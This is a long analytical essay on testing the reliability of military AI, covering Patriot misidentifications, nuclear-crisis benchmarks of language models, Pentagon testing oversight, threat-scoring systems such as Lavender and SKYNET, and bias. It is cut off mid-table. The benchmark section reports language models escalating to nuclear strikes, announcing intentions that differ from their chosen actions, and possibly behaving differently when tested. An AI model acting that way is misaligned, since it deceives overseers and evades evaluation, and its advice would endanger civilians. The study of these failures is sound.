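The Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles, and the US Army has used it since the 1980s. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in less than a fortnight, killing three airmen.

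On the night of 22–23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide. Believing that they were under attack, they fired, and both airmen died. A British board of inquiry published its findings in 2004 and identified several causes:

- The computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered types from around the world and not just those that Iraq might have.
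- The crew had trained to recognise generic threats, with little practice in spotting false alarms.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace.
- The Tornado did not answer the radio signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself as friendly, probably because of a power failure.

An American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft, but hurt no one. Later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing its pilot.

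A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had done its main job well. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight certain successes and one probable one. But Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks, and the army had taught operators to trust the software. In this war, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The task force calculated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely error could kill someone.

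Two shoot-downs in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000. To rule out a rate that high before the war, testers would have needed about 60,000 flights past a Patriot without a shoot-down, in traffic like that of the war, and no peacetime exercise comes close to that.

The new conditions do not excuse every failure, however. The task force found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had already performed badly in many training exercises. The army therefore knew about the fault from these tests before it went to war, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a fix.

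### Perfection, the average soldier or the best alternative

The acceptable failure rate depends partly on what the system is compared with. Perfection is the wrong standard because no finite number of trials could establish it, and requiring it would also rule out artillery and soldiers.

Arkin's comparison with ordinary soldiers requires an accurate error rate for soldiers, which the coalition in northern Iraq did not have. Even with perfect records, a test would need about 2,300 comparable attacks by soldiers and as many by the machine to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between an error rate of 2% for soldiers and 1% for the machine. The average for soldiers also includes missions that the machine will never carry out.

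A better test compares the machine with the best alternative the army has for that attack. That may be a person and a machine together, a different weapon, or waiting until the target leaves a village. If a human reviewer would catch some of the machine's mistakes without adding others, the machine alone fails this test, even if it makes half as many mistakes as soldiers do. The test also fits the legal duty to choose the least harmful weapon that would achieve the aim of the attack.

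Comparing a system with the alternatives can't replace the threshold, because the best option may still be terrible. An army could also make a machine look good by neglecting the alternatives, for instance by failing to train reviewers. A system should therefore meet the threshold first and then beat the available alternatives.

A weapon also doesn't pass or fail once and for all. Wood and colleagues observe that whether its use is permissible usually depends far more on the context and the limits on its use than on the system itself. States have no agreed figure for reliability, since the UN experts removed even the word "reliability" from their text.

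### Language models as military advisers

A tester can show a drone 3,000 vehicles and count its mistakes. When an officer asks a language model how to respond to a crisis, there may be no agreed answer to compare its advice with. Testers can still check whether the model gives the same advice when asked the same question twice, and whether irrelevant changes to the question alter that advice.

In a 2024 experiment, now mainly of historical interest, Rivera and colleagues had language models play invented nations in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) partly repeated the experiment, with eight nations, 14 simulated days and ten runs of each simulation. It scored every action, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. Two simple, non-technical interventions substantially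 reduced escalation. Careful users can therefore make a model more restrained, but its restraint depends on how someone has set it up.

The largest recent test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios about nuclear policy. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state faces a crisis and the model must recommend one of five options, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences to the text. They gave each model every prompt five times, shuffling the options each time, which produced about 380,000 answers.

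All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and at least four agreed on 67%. If each question had one right answer and the model's most common answer was always right, at least 18% of all the answers would be wrong. That counts one wrong answer in five on the 24% of prompts where a single answer differed, and at least two in five on the remaining 33%. This is not a measured error rate, because some of the questions may have several defensible answers. The models also ran at a setting that adds randomness. An army could reduce the randomness, but that would make the advice more repeatable, not better.

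The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons also varied by model, from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro had both the highest share of answers choosing no escalation (58%) and the highest share choosing nuclear use (1.9%). A buyer who looked only at how cautious it usually was would miss the rare extreme answers. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues accept that such differences may be strategically sensible, but they could not assess this with their study design.

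*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the language of the question affects the advice. Nine models each advised an imaginary country, Alpha, in the last round of a contest with Beta over a resource. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, Beta cannot retaliate, and a launch guarantees victory. In one scenario, Alpha is already winning, so a launch is unnecessary. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4.6's results in that scenario, with 30 runs per version of the prompt.

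| Language of the prompt | Added instruction | Runs in which the model launched |
|---|---|---|
| English | None | 40% |
| Japanese | None | 0% |
| English | Reason in English | 93% |
| English | Reason in Japanese | 37% |
| Japanese | Reason in English | 80% |
| Japanese | Reason in Japanese | 7% |

An instruction to reason in English more than doubled the launch rate for the English prompt, although the instruction had nothing to do with strategy. Asking for Japanese reasoning greatly reduced launches. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of language.

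These percentages are weak evidence of how often a model would recommend a real nuclear strike. Touchent presented the task as an academic game, told the models that their leaders expected to win and didn't mention civilians. The samples are also small. By the rule of three, no launches in 30 runs shows only that the launch rate is below about 10%. The experiment does show that a change with no bearing on the decision can reverse it, and an army that tested the model only in English would not have found this out.

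Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had models play whole crises against each other. Each turn, a model announced its intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Over more than 300 turns, according to Touchent's summary, all the models readily crossed nuclear thresholds. Jensen and colleagues add that threats provoked escalation more often than they made the other side yield, and that models under pressure reduced their violence but never made concessions or withdrew.

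Models may also behave differently because they are being tested, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests. That would be another gap between test and battlefield behaviour, which conventional weapons don't have because they can't recognise a test.

All these experiments concern choices rather than factual errors, which are a more immediate danger in targeting and easier to test. Testers could write mock intelligence files with known contents, such as an unconfirmed report of a launcher beside a school, and count how often a model's summary omits the word "unconfirmed". To show that this happens in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summaries, they would again need about 3,000 summaries without a single such omission. They would also have to repeat the test for each new model, and developers have already replaced most of the models in the experiments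 above.

Armies are unlikely to wait for such results. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the Pentagon's January strategy calls for faster adoption of AI and makes the "objectivity" of models a primary criterion for buying them. Consistency would be easier to measure than objectivity, and it is hard to call a model's advice objective if it changes when the same question is repeated.

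### The American testing rules

Directive 3000.09 covers much of what a good test needs, but it sets no numerical threshold for reliability. The Department of Defense requires realistic tests against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures, and an analysis of unexpected behaviour. If developers change a system after its first operational test, they must check that its critical safety features still work. The military must also keep monitoring for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for more testing.

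The definition of "failure" is sensibly broad, covering human error, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", so the army could not have dismissed the Tornado's destruction as the crew's fault or bad luck. But the directive requires the military only to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum reliability thresholds but does not specify them. The standard of testing must fit the possible consequences of a mistake. This resembles a threshold that rises with k, but the directive gives no formula.

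The rules also require tests to show that the military can quickly reprogram a system with new data, but each change may make earlier test results obsolete. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review. The tests would still be required, but senior officials would no longer have to check the results before the weapon reached the troops.

Independent checking falls largely to the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon office that oversees tests of whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Hegseth ordered it to shrink in May 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that this cut about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request proposes cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. It is unclear how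 far the two budget figures overlap.

The office had 173 weapon programmes on its list in 2025. Its remaining staff told auditors for GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that they had taken on more programmes, or ones in unfamiliar fields. They said troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings, and they feared that the armed services would use a fast-track buying route to avoid some tests. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that only 15 of roughly 110 active fast-track efforts were on the office's list in February 2026.

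The cuts did streamline some processes, and an earlier GAO review found that the Pentagon's testing policies often neglected good practice, such as involving testers early and testing in repeated rounds. Hegseth, quoted by KJZZ, says that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". That might justify shorter tests for a cheap reconnaissance drone, but it is a weak reason to have fewer people who can judge whether a weapon attacks the right targets.

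In August 2026 the office also took its public reports offline. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. The concern is reasonable, because a list of the conditions in which a weapon fails would help an enemy create them. But the law requires the office to publish its annual reports, and outsiders are now less likely to notice a known fault that nobody has fixed, like the one in the Patriot's identification equipment.

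The Senate committee's draft defence bill would also make the shrunken office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons function as expected against adaptive enemies. Senator Gallego's office has asked the Pentagon how it will limit the risks if its rewritten directive compresses testing. In the GAO's survey of ten military AI projects, six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Testing is meant to find such risks, so the other four projects may be more worrying if nobody looked for them.

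### When a system is not reliable enough

A system is too unreliable to decide on force by itself if any of these is true:

- **Untested conditions.** The place, weather, civilian traffic, enemy tactics or software version differ materially from those in the tests.
- **No adequate bound.** The tests have not shown that its error rate is below the level the threshold allows. What counts is the upper limit from the rule of three or a similar calculation, so a record of no errors in 50 trials counts as a possible 6%.
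- **Undetectable failures.** Nobody could notice that the system is failing in time to prevent serious harm.

The requirement to detect failures applies even to a system with a proven low error rate, because the proof may be wrong. If a hidden flaw makes one attack in ten wrongful, an army that makes 1,000 attacks a day and takes three days to assess the damage will make about 300 wrongful attacks before anyone notices the pattern.

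| System | Conditions tested? | Error rate bounded? | Failures detectable in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's anti-missile gun, far from civilian air traffic | Largely | Possibly, for the types of missile in the tests | Often not for a single shot, but the crew can switch the gun off afterwards |
| Loitering munition over a busy town | Only if the tests included crowded streets | Doubtful | Not if the radio link fails |
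| Patriot in Iraq, 2003 | Not with so many friendly aircraft | No | Not before the first deaths, and a second shoot-down followed 11 days later |
| Automated nuclear launch | No | No | No |

Under this definition, an untested system counts as unreliable even if it is excellent. Arkin could object that civilians die while the army tests a safer machine. The army can shorten that delay by running the software alongside the people who make the decisions and recording what the software would have attacked. At 1,000 targets a day, this would produce 3,000 trials in three days. The army would still have to find out which of those targets were real, and armies often never find out.

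The ship's gun is the hardest case in the table, because a captain under missile attack may reasonably switch it on even if it doesn't meet the definition. He would be accepting a risk he can't measure well, rather than relying on a system that someone has shown to be reliable.

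## How threat scores for people are built and used

Members of an armed group may look like everyone else, so an army trying to find them in a city has to infer membership from what people do, such as whom they call, where they sleep and how often they change phones. A threat score expresses that inference as a number. Threat scores are much harder to test than software that recognises vehicles, because testers can film a known vehicle thousands of times but rarely know for certain who belongs to a secret organisation.

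### From known members to a cut-off

To build a threat score, analysts first list people they believe to be members of the group, as examples for the software to learn from. They have to assume that the list is correct and that the people on it are typical members. Commanders and people who talk carelessly are easier to identify than cautious junior fighters, so the list may include too many of them. If the analysts also count police officers as members, the software will learn to find police officers too.

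Next, the army collects traces of everyone's behaviour. Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described such a "target machine" in his 2021 book, *The Human-Machine Team*. His examples of suspicious traces include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. This step assumes that each phone has one user and that a trace means the same thing whoever leaves it. A fighter may change phones to avoid surveillance, while his neighbour may be replacing one that a bomb destroyed.

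Developers then train a model to find traces that are more common among the examples than in the rest of the population. They seldom have a matching list of confirmed civilians, so they use positive-unlabelled learning, in which some people are labelled "member" and everyone else has no label. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) reports that in February 2023 an officer of Unit 8200 described a tool of this kind as a way of "finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender, the Israeli system that scored people in Gaza, or something built on the same technology.

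The crudest version of the method treats everyone without a label as innocent, so it misclassifies the people the army is looking for, the members it doesn't yet know. The computer scientists Charles Elkan and Keith Noto published a correction in 2008. Let s be the share of people with a given pattern of traces who are on the list of known members, and let c be the share of all members, known and unknown, who are on the list. If the list is a random sample of all members, the share of people with that pattern who are members is s/c.

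Suppose 100 people share a pattern and ten of them are on the army's list of known members. If the army knows a quarter of all members, about 40 of the 100 are members, but if it knows half, only about 20 are. The same pattern therefore justifies a score of 40% or 20%, depending on how many members the army has failed to find. The army can estimate that number only by making further assumptions, and its list is rarely a random sample of members.

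The model then scores everyone, including people unlike any of the examples. This assumes that resembling a member is evidence of being one, which is true only to the extent that civilians resemble members less often than other members do. A militant's cousins, neighbours and customers may all be in his WhatsApp groups. It also assumes that the patterns last, but in a war whole populations move and change phones.

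Finally, officers pick a cut-off, because the model can only rank people.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *Lavender*, the fullest account of such a system, in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war in Gaza and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets.

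By their account, the army had reserved the term "human target" for senior militants. An officer had to check the evidence against each one, find his home and find out when he was there. After Hamas led the attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, whatever his rank. It had not routinely tracked junior members and did not know who they were. Lavender gave almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100, and at its peak it marked 37,000 people as possible targets.

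For about two weeks, officers used Lavender only as an aid. Intelligence staff then checked several hundred of the people it had marked and found it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then approved its lists wholesale, and officers no longer had to look at the raw intelligence or ask why the software had picked someone.

A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, usually by listening to the voice, because Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings. This check could reveal that a militant's wife was using his phone, but not that another man was. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man.

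Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man came home. The air force then often bombed the house, usually at night and, for junior men, with unguided bombs. Two officers said the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Another recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

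B. defended the system with an argument similar to Arkin's, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. But the army's alternative was the slower process it had used before the war, in which someone examined the evidence against each person. Another officer argued that a junior militant wasn't worth that much of an analyst's time. If so, the army could have left junior militants off the list, since the law doesn't require it to attack every militant it finds.

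### What the army denies and what nobody has verified

The Israel Defense Forces told the Guardian in April 2024 that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It said Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. A spokesman added that Lavender was not a list of people eligible for attack. UPI (2024) found that distinction unclear, because Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, which makes a database of Hamas members a list of potential targets.

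The denial of any prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. The head of Unit 8200's AI centre, introduced as Colonel Yoav, described software that learned from known militants and then rated other Palestinians by how closely they resembled those militants. He said the software had helped find Hamas missile commanders in 2021. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. The lecture is good evidence that the army had a scoring tool, but it does not show how officers used it in 2023.

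On the other points, both accounts may be accurate, because the army cites its rules and the officers describe their work. The IDF (2024) says, in an explanation last updated in October 2026, that a person can't be made a target solely because he is listed in Lavender. A military source quoted in JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’* lists the stages after the intelligence work as planning, legal review, a commander's authorisation and a reassessment if new information arrives. These stages would catch a wrongly marked civilian only if someone at one of them re-examined who he was. A planner can choose the bomb and a lawyer can weigh the harm to the neighbours while both rely on the analyst's judgement that the man is a fighter.

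*NAZA*, a film by Abraham and Rachel Szor, reopened the dispute in September 2026. It draws on interviews with 24 unnamed people described as Israeli soldiers, mostly from intelligence. One puts Lavender's error rate at 15% and says it attributed 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* points out that the film gives no date, place or second source for its claim that a Lavender error killed an elderly woman and her family. Some of the testimony had appeared in Abraham's earlier articles, so the film doesn't independently confirm those articles.

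| Claim | Evidence for it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The army had software that scored people by their likeness to known militants | Footage of an officer's private lecture, his slides and Sariel's book | Proof that the tool in the lecture was Lavender |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four of the unnamed officers | The list, and how many people on it the army attacked |
| It was right about 90% of them | Unnamed officers who knew of an internal check | The sample, the method and the definition of a member |
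| Review took about 20 seconds and covered only the target's sex | Mainly B., with support from other unnamed officers | Records showing how common this was |
| The army accepted up to 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant | Unnamed officers, and a separate New York Times investigation that reported the same limit | The orders themselves |

The evidence for the civilian limit is stronger than for most of the other claims, and some of it comes from a critic of the film. TheWrap's guest column *‘NAZA’ Claims About IDF Action in Gaza Deserve a Closer Look* faults Abraham for not checking his sources' accounts against specific strikes. It praises the New York Times for interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials in 2024, and repeats the newspaper's finding that the army raised its limit to 20 civilians per strike on 7 October 2023 and cut it to 10 a month later. In a ten-page reply to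 the film, summarised in Fabian's *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*, the army says its directives never automatically approved strikes endangering a fixed number of civilians. That may be literally true even if the newspaper is right, because setting a limit does not mean automatically approving every strike within it.

The army also argues that the film's witnesses saw only the early stages of targeting. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that some of them had worked on final authorisation, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*. The witnesses have an obvious reason to stay anonymous, but while they do, outsiders can't tell which account is right.

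### What "10% error" means

The reported 10% is the share of people marked by Lavender who were not members. On a list of 37,000, that would be 3,700 people. Gaza has more than two million civilians, so the share of civilians marked by mistake would be less than 0.2%, not 10%. The figure does not measure how many members Lavender missed.

Even for the list itself, the 10% error rate is less exact than it sounds. If the staff checked 300 names and found 30 mistakes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 14%, or between 2,600 and 5,200 people. The staff also did the check in the first weeks of the war, before most of Gaza's people had fled their homes and many had changed phones.

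A more serious problem is how the staff defined a mistake. They checked for affiliation with Hamas, which also governed Gaza and employed its police and rescue workers. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a rescue worker marked by Lavender as a correct identification. The legal test is narrower, because the person must belong to the armed wing or be taking a direct part in the fighting. By that test, the error rate could be much higher than 10%.

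The figure also leaves out everyone else in the building. Suppose an army bombs 100 homes, each containing one marked man and five relatives, and everyone dies. If 90% of the marked men are fighters, the dead are 90 fighters and 510 civilians. Some of these strikes might be lawful despite the expected deaths of relatives, if the target was important enough. In the ten homes with no fighter, the strikes killed the relatives for no military gain.

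### When the cut-off moves

B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower scores because their superiors kept shouting for more targets. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their legal study of Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) infer from such accounts that the army adjusted the cut-off score to the aircraft and bombs available. A man with a score of 78 might then become a target from one day to the next, even though he had done nothing new and nobody had learned anything new about him.

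The reported figures allow a rough estimate of how a lower cut-off affects errors. If 37,000 names with 10% errors and 65,000 with 15% came from the same system at two settings, the longer list would contain about 9,750 mistakes instead of 3,700. Of the 28,000 people added, more than one in five would be wrongly marked, about twice the rate on the shorter list. This is only an illustration, because the film's figure counts phone numbers, and one person may have several.

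Officers can also widen a list without lowering the cut-off, by changing the definition of a member. B. recalled periods when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly and Lavender began to list police officers and civil defence staff. He thought it a shame to waste bombs on them, since they didn't really endanger soldiers. This change is harder to spot afterwards than a lower cut-off, because the required score stays the same while its meaning changes, so an army would need to record both the definition and the cut-off.

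### SKYNET

The best-known American example is SKYNET, a National Security Agency (NSA) programme described in slides that Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published in 2015. The NSA analysed the phone records of about 55 million people in Pakistan to find al-Qaeda's couriers. The agency looked for habits such as swapping SIM cards, receiving calls without making any, and travelling between certain cities.

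Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, received the highest score. The slides labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. The software had apparently found a real resemblance between him and a courier, but it came from his job. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and reporting on militants involves visiting and calling some of the same people as a courier does.

The NSA tested the model with data on seven known couriers and 100,000 randomly chosen phone users, training it on six couriers and checking whether it could find the seventh. With a cut-off that missed half the couriers, the model wrongly flagged 0.18% of the other users, and a refined version flagged 0.008%. Among 55 million people, those rates would wrongly flag about 99,000 and 4,400 people. Patrick Ball, a statistician who has analysed evidence of war crimes, told Ars Technica in 2016 that there were far too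 few known terrorists to train and test such a model.

The Ars Technica headline suggested that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people. The slides do not support this. As Martin Robbins objected in the Guardian, they do not show that anyone ordered a strike on the basis of a score. A courier is often more useful alive, and the CIA found bin Laden by tracking one. In 2018 a judge dismissed Zaidan's claim against the US government because he had not plausibly shown that he was on a kill list. Still, Michael Hayden, a former head of both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014, "We kill people based on metadata", meaning records of who called whom, when and from where. The leaked slides do not show how much other evidence the agencies required.

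### Signature strikes

The United States has also killed people without knowing their names, in "signature strikes", which the CIA used in Pakistan from about 2008. Analysts watch for a pattern of behaviour, such as armed men gathering at a suspected training camp, and treat the pattern itself as grounds for an attack. This resembles threat scoring, except that analysts judge the behaviour by eye instead of calculating a score.

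The reliability of a signature depends on how rarely civilians show it. An attacker doesn't need to know the target's name. Soldiers in ordinary wars rarely do, and firing a mortar is enough to identify a man as a target. In a 2013 article, Kevin Jon Heller sorted the reported signatures by whether they could legally justify an attack. Handling explosives could, but being a man of military age in a militant area or associating with known militants could not. By that standard, sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant could not justify an attack either, however much it raised someone's threat score.

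On 17 March 2011, American missiles killed about 40 people at an open-air meeting in Datta Khel, Pakistan. American officials maintained that all of them had acted like militants linked to al-Qaeda. Pakistani officials and survivors said that most were elders and other local men who had met to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. In January 2015, after hundreds of hours of surveillance, the CIA struck an al-Qaeda compound without knowing that two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto, were inside. Both were killed. The signature correctly identified the compound as one al-Qaeda was using, but it did not account for everyone inside.

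The government's method of counting casualties also made it harder to learn from such mistakes. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the government counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. This method would record few mistaken killings of men, even if many of those killed were civilians.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

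Access Now's *Ceasefire in Gaza* describes Lavender as the apex of predictive policing, which uses data to forecast who will commit crimes or where crimes will happen. The comparison is useful because researchers can study the results of police software much more easily than those of a secret military system.

In 2013 Chicago's police began using the Strategic Subject List, which named the people a model rated most likely to be involved in a shooting, as attacker or victim. The pilot version listed 426 people and relied heavily on whether someone had been arrested alongside people who were later killed. The police were supposed to use the list for prevention, for instance by visiting people to warn them and offer help.

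In a RAND Corporation study published in 2016, Jessica Saunders and her colleagues compared people on the pilot list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting, but they were nearly three times as likely to be arrested for one. Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims during the study period had been on the list. The researchers thought officers might have used the list to find suspects after shootings. If so, those arrests aren't evidence that the predictions were right, because the list helped to produce them.

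The police later revised the model and scored people from 0 to 500. In 2016 they said that more than 70% of the people shot that year were on the list. This is weak evidence that the model had improved, because a version published in 2017 covered nearly 400,000 people, and a list of that size will include many victims even if it ranks them badly. The police abandoned the programme in 2019. In January 2020 Chicago's inspector general reported that the scores were unreliable, that staff were poorly trained, and that the programme may have penalised people for arrests that never led to a conviction.

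Error rates don't measure how being listed affects a person. Robert McDaniel, a Chicago man with no record of violence, told The Verge that police officers and a social worker came to his home in 2013 because of the list. Neighbours suspected him of being an informer, and he was later shot twice. He blames the visit for the shootings.

### Opening an inquiry or justifying an attack

Analysts can use the same scoring software to choose whom to investigate next, or they can accept its score in place of reasons to kill someone. The army says Lavender helped analysts begin an inquiry, but in B.'s account, only the target's sex and the number of civilians nearby remained to be considered after a target had been scored.

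A real inquiry requires someone to look for evidence that the score doesn't already contain, and to be free to clear the person. A report that a man was seen carrying a rocket would be new evidence, whereas his phone contacts already helped to produce the score. Even a sophisticated check may not test whether the score is right. TRT World's *How Israeli military’s AI is marking Gaza children, civilians for death*, from the Turkish state broadcaster, summarises a Washington Post report that soldiers matched live pictures of people in their homes with photographs of suspected Hamas members in Lavender's database. A match can confirm that the man in the house is the man in the database, but it provides no evidence that he is a fighter.

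An army could test its procedure by counting how many names its analysts reject. If 10% of the names on the list are wrong and the analysts reject almost none, they are not conducting an inquiry, even if the rules require one. Spending four hours on each of 37,000 names would take 100 analysts, working 50 hours a week, about seven months. An army that can't spare the analysts could use the scores to choose a few thousand names to examine properly, and not attack the rest until it has more evidence.

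A weak score can be good enough to start an inquiry, because a wrong inquiry does much less harm than a wrong attack. McDaniel's case suggests that a wrong inquiry can still do harm, and a system that watches two million people to find a few thousand also takes away the privacy of all the others.

### Systems reported in 2025 and 2026

Britain provides the clearest recent example of a government scoring how dangerous its own people are. In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch revealed that the justice ministry was developing a tool to predict which people known to the authorities might commit murder. The ministry said the project was only for research. A score used only for research is not used to open an inquiry or justify any action, but Chicago's list also began with a more limited purpose than it later served.

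Woodcock and Rehak cite a figure from the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems of 850,000 targets detected in real time in Gaza and Lebanon between October 2023 and the end of 2025, or about 1,000 a day. This total includes Lebanon and may count the same vehicle or person many times, so it doesn't support Woodcock's suggestion that the Israeli army had targeted half or more of Gaza's population and infrastructure. There is also no evidence that these detections came from Lavender.

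Israel may also be moving beyond scores. In March 2025, +972, Local Call and the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was training a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations so that analysts could ask it about particular people. Such a model might write that a man "appears to be linked" to Hamas. If officers keep a log, an auditor can find out when they lowered a cut-off score from 90 to 80, but a written answer has no cut-off to record. Testers would have to question the model about many people whose status they already knew to find out how strong a link must be before the model reports it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armies are adopting AI faster than they test it.

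## How threat scores become biased against groups

A threat score can be accurate on average and still be wrong much more often about migrants or people from one district. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines bias as an unintended leaning towards or against certain people that is "systemic and unfair". The word "unfair" matters because every useful score leans towards some people. Software should score rocket crews above civilians, but it is biased if it also gives civilians high scores because they share a dialect with the crews.

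### Five routes

Bias can enter through the training examples, because someone labelled a "member" may only have been suspected or arrested. In 2006, researchers at Seton Hall University studied the Pentagon's summaries of its evidence against prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. Where the summaries named a captor, it was mostly Pakistan or the Northern Alliance, an Afghan militia coalition, at a time when the United States was offering large bounties. Software trained on a list of these prisoners would learn partly to recognise foreigners who were easy to hand over for a bounty, as well as traits al-Qaeda members shared.

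Uneven surveillance can bias threat scores even when the labels are correct. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 residents, including 100 fighters. If an army can monitor 80% of the phones in the first district and 20% in the second, it will find about 80 fighters in the first and 20 in the second. A model trained on those records will treat living in the first district as a sign of danger. In November 2023, the UN's humanitarian office reported that soldiers in Gaza were making displaced people show their identity cards and undergo what appeared to be face scans, according to the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*. The army probably gained more data on people who went through these checks than on people who stayed where they were.

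A model can also single out a group that nobody named, through a trait its members share. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) gives the example of prepaid phone cards, which may be used by fighters to avoid surveillance and by migrant workers for ordinary reasons. Similarly, groups of armed men may be hunting or celebrating. Lavender, the Israeli scoring system, reportedly included names and nicknames among its indicators, and names often run in families and religious communities.

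Sensors can be less accurate for some people than for others. The Lieber Institute cites a New York Times report that Israel's Unit 8200 used tools including Google Photos to pick out faces in crowds and in grainy drone footage. Whistleblowers said that such systems had flagged civilians as wanted militants and soldiers had wrongly arrested and interrogated them.

Finally, records of an army's own actions can become training data for its models. If the army divides 100 patrols between the two districts in proportion to past finds, it sends 80 to the first and 20 to the second. Since the districts are equally dangerous, the patrols again find four times as many fighters in the first, and the new records seem to confirm the old ones. The American practice of counting all men of military age killed in a strike zone as combatants would have a similar effect on any model trained on those counts,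 though nobody has publicly shown that this happened.

Bias can also cause software to miss civilians. Software that uses phone activity to estimate how many people are near a target will miss people without phones, and a detector trained on few pictures of wheelchairs may miss the people who use them. About 16% of people have disabilities in peacetime and up to 30% during a conflict, according to figures cited by SIPRI, so a model trained on pre-war data becomes less accurate as the war goes on. A commander who relies on such systems will underestimate the harm to civilians when weighing whether to attack.

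### Why a score cannot be fair in every way

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants in American courts will reoffend. Among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The program's developer replied that people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. Both claims were largely right. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot be equal across them in all these ways at once.

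To prove this for flags, let p be the base rate of fighters in a group, t the share of fighters whom the software flags, and v the share of flags that are right.

1. Out of N people, Np are fighters, and the software correctly flags Npt of them.
2. If a share v of all flags is right, there are (1 − v)/v wrong flags for every right one, so the software wrongly flags Npt × (1 − v)/v civilians.
3. The group has N(1 − p) civilians. Dividing by that number gives the false-positive rate, p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t.

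If t and v are the same in two groups, the false-positive rates can be equal only if the base rates are equal or the flags are never wrong. Here are two groups of 100,000 people, with 70% of fighters caught and 80% of flags right in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 1% |
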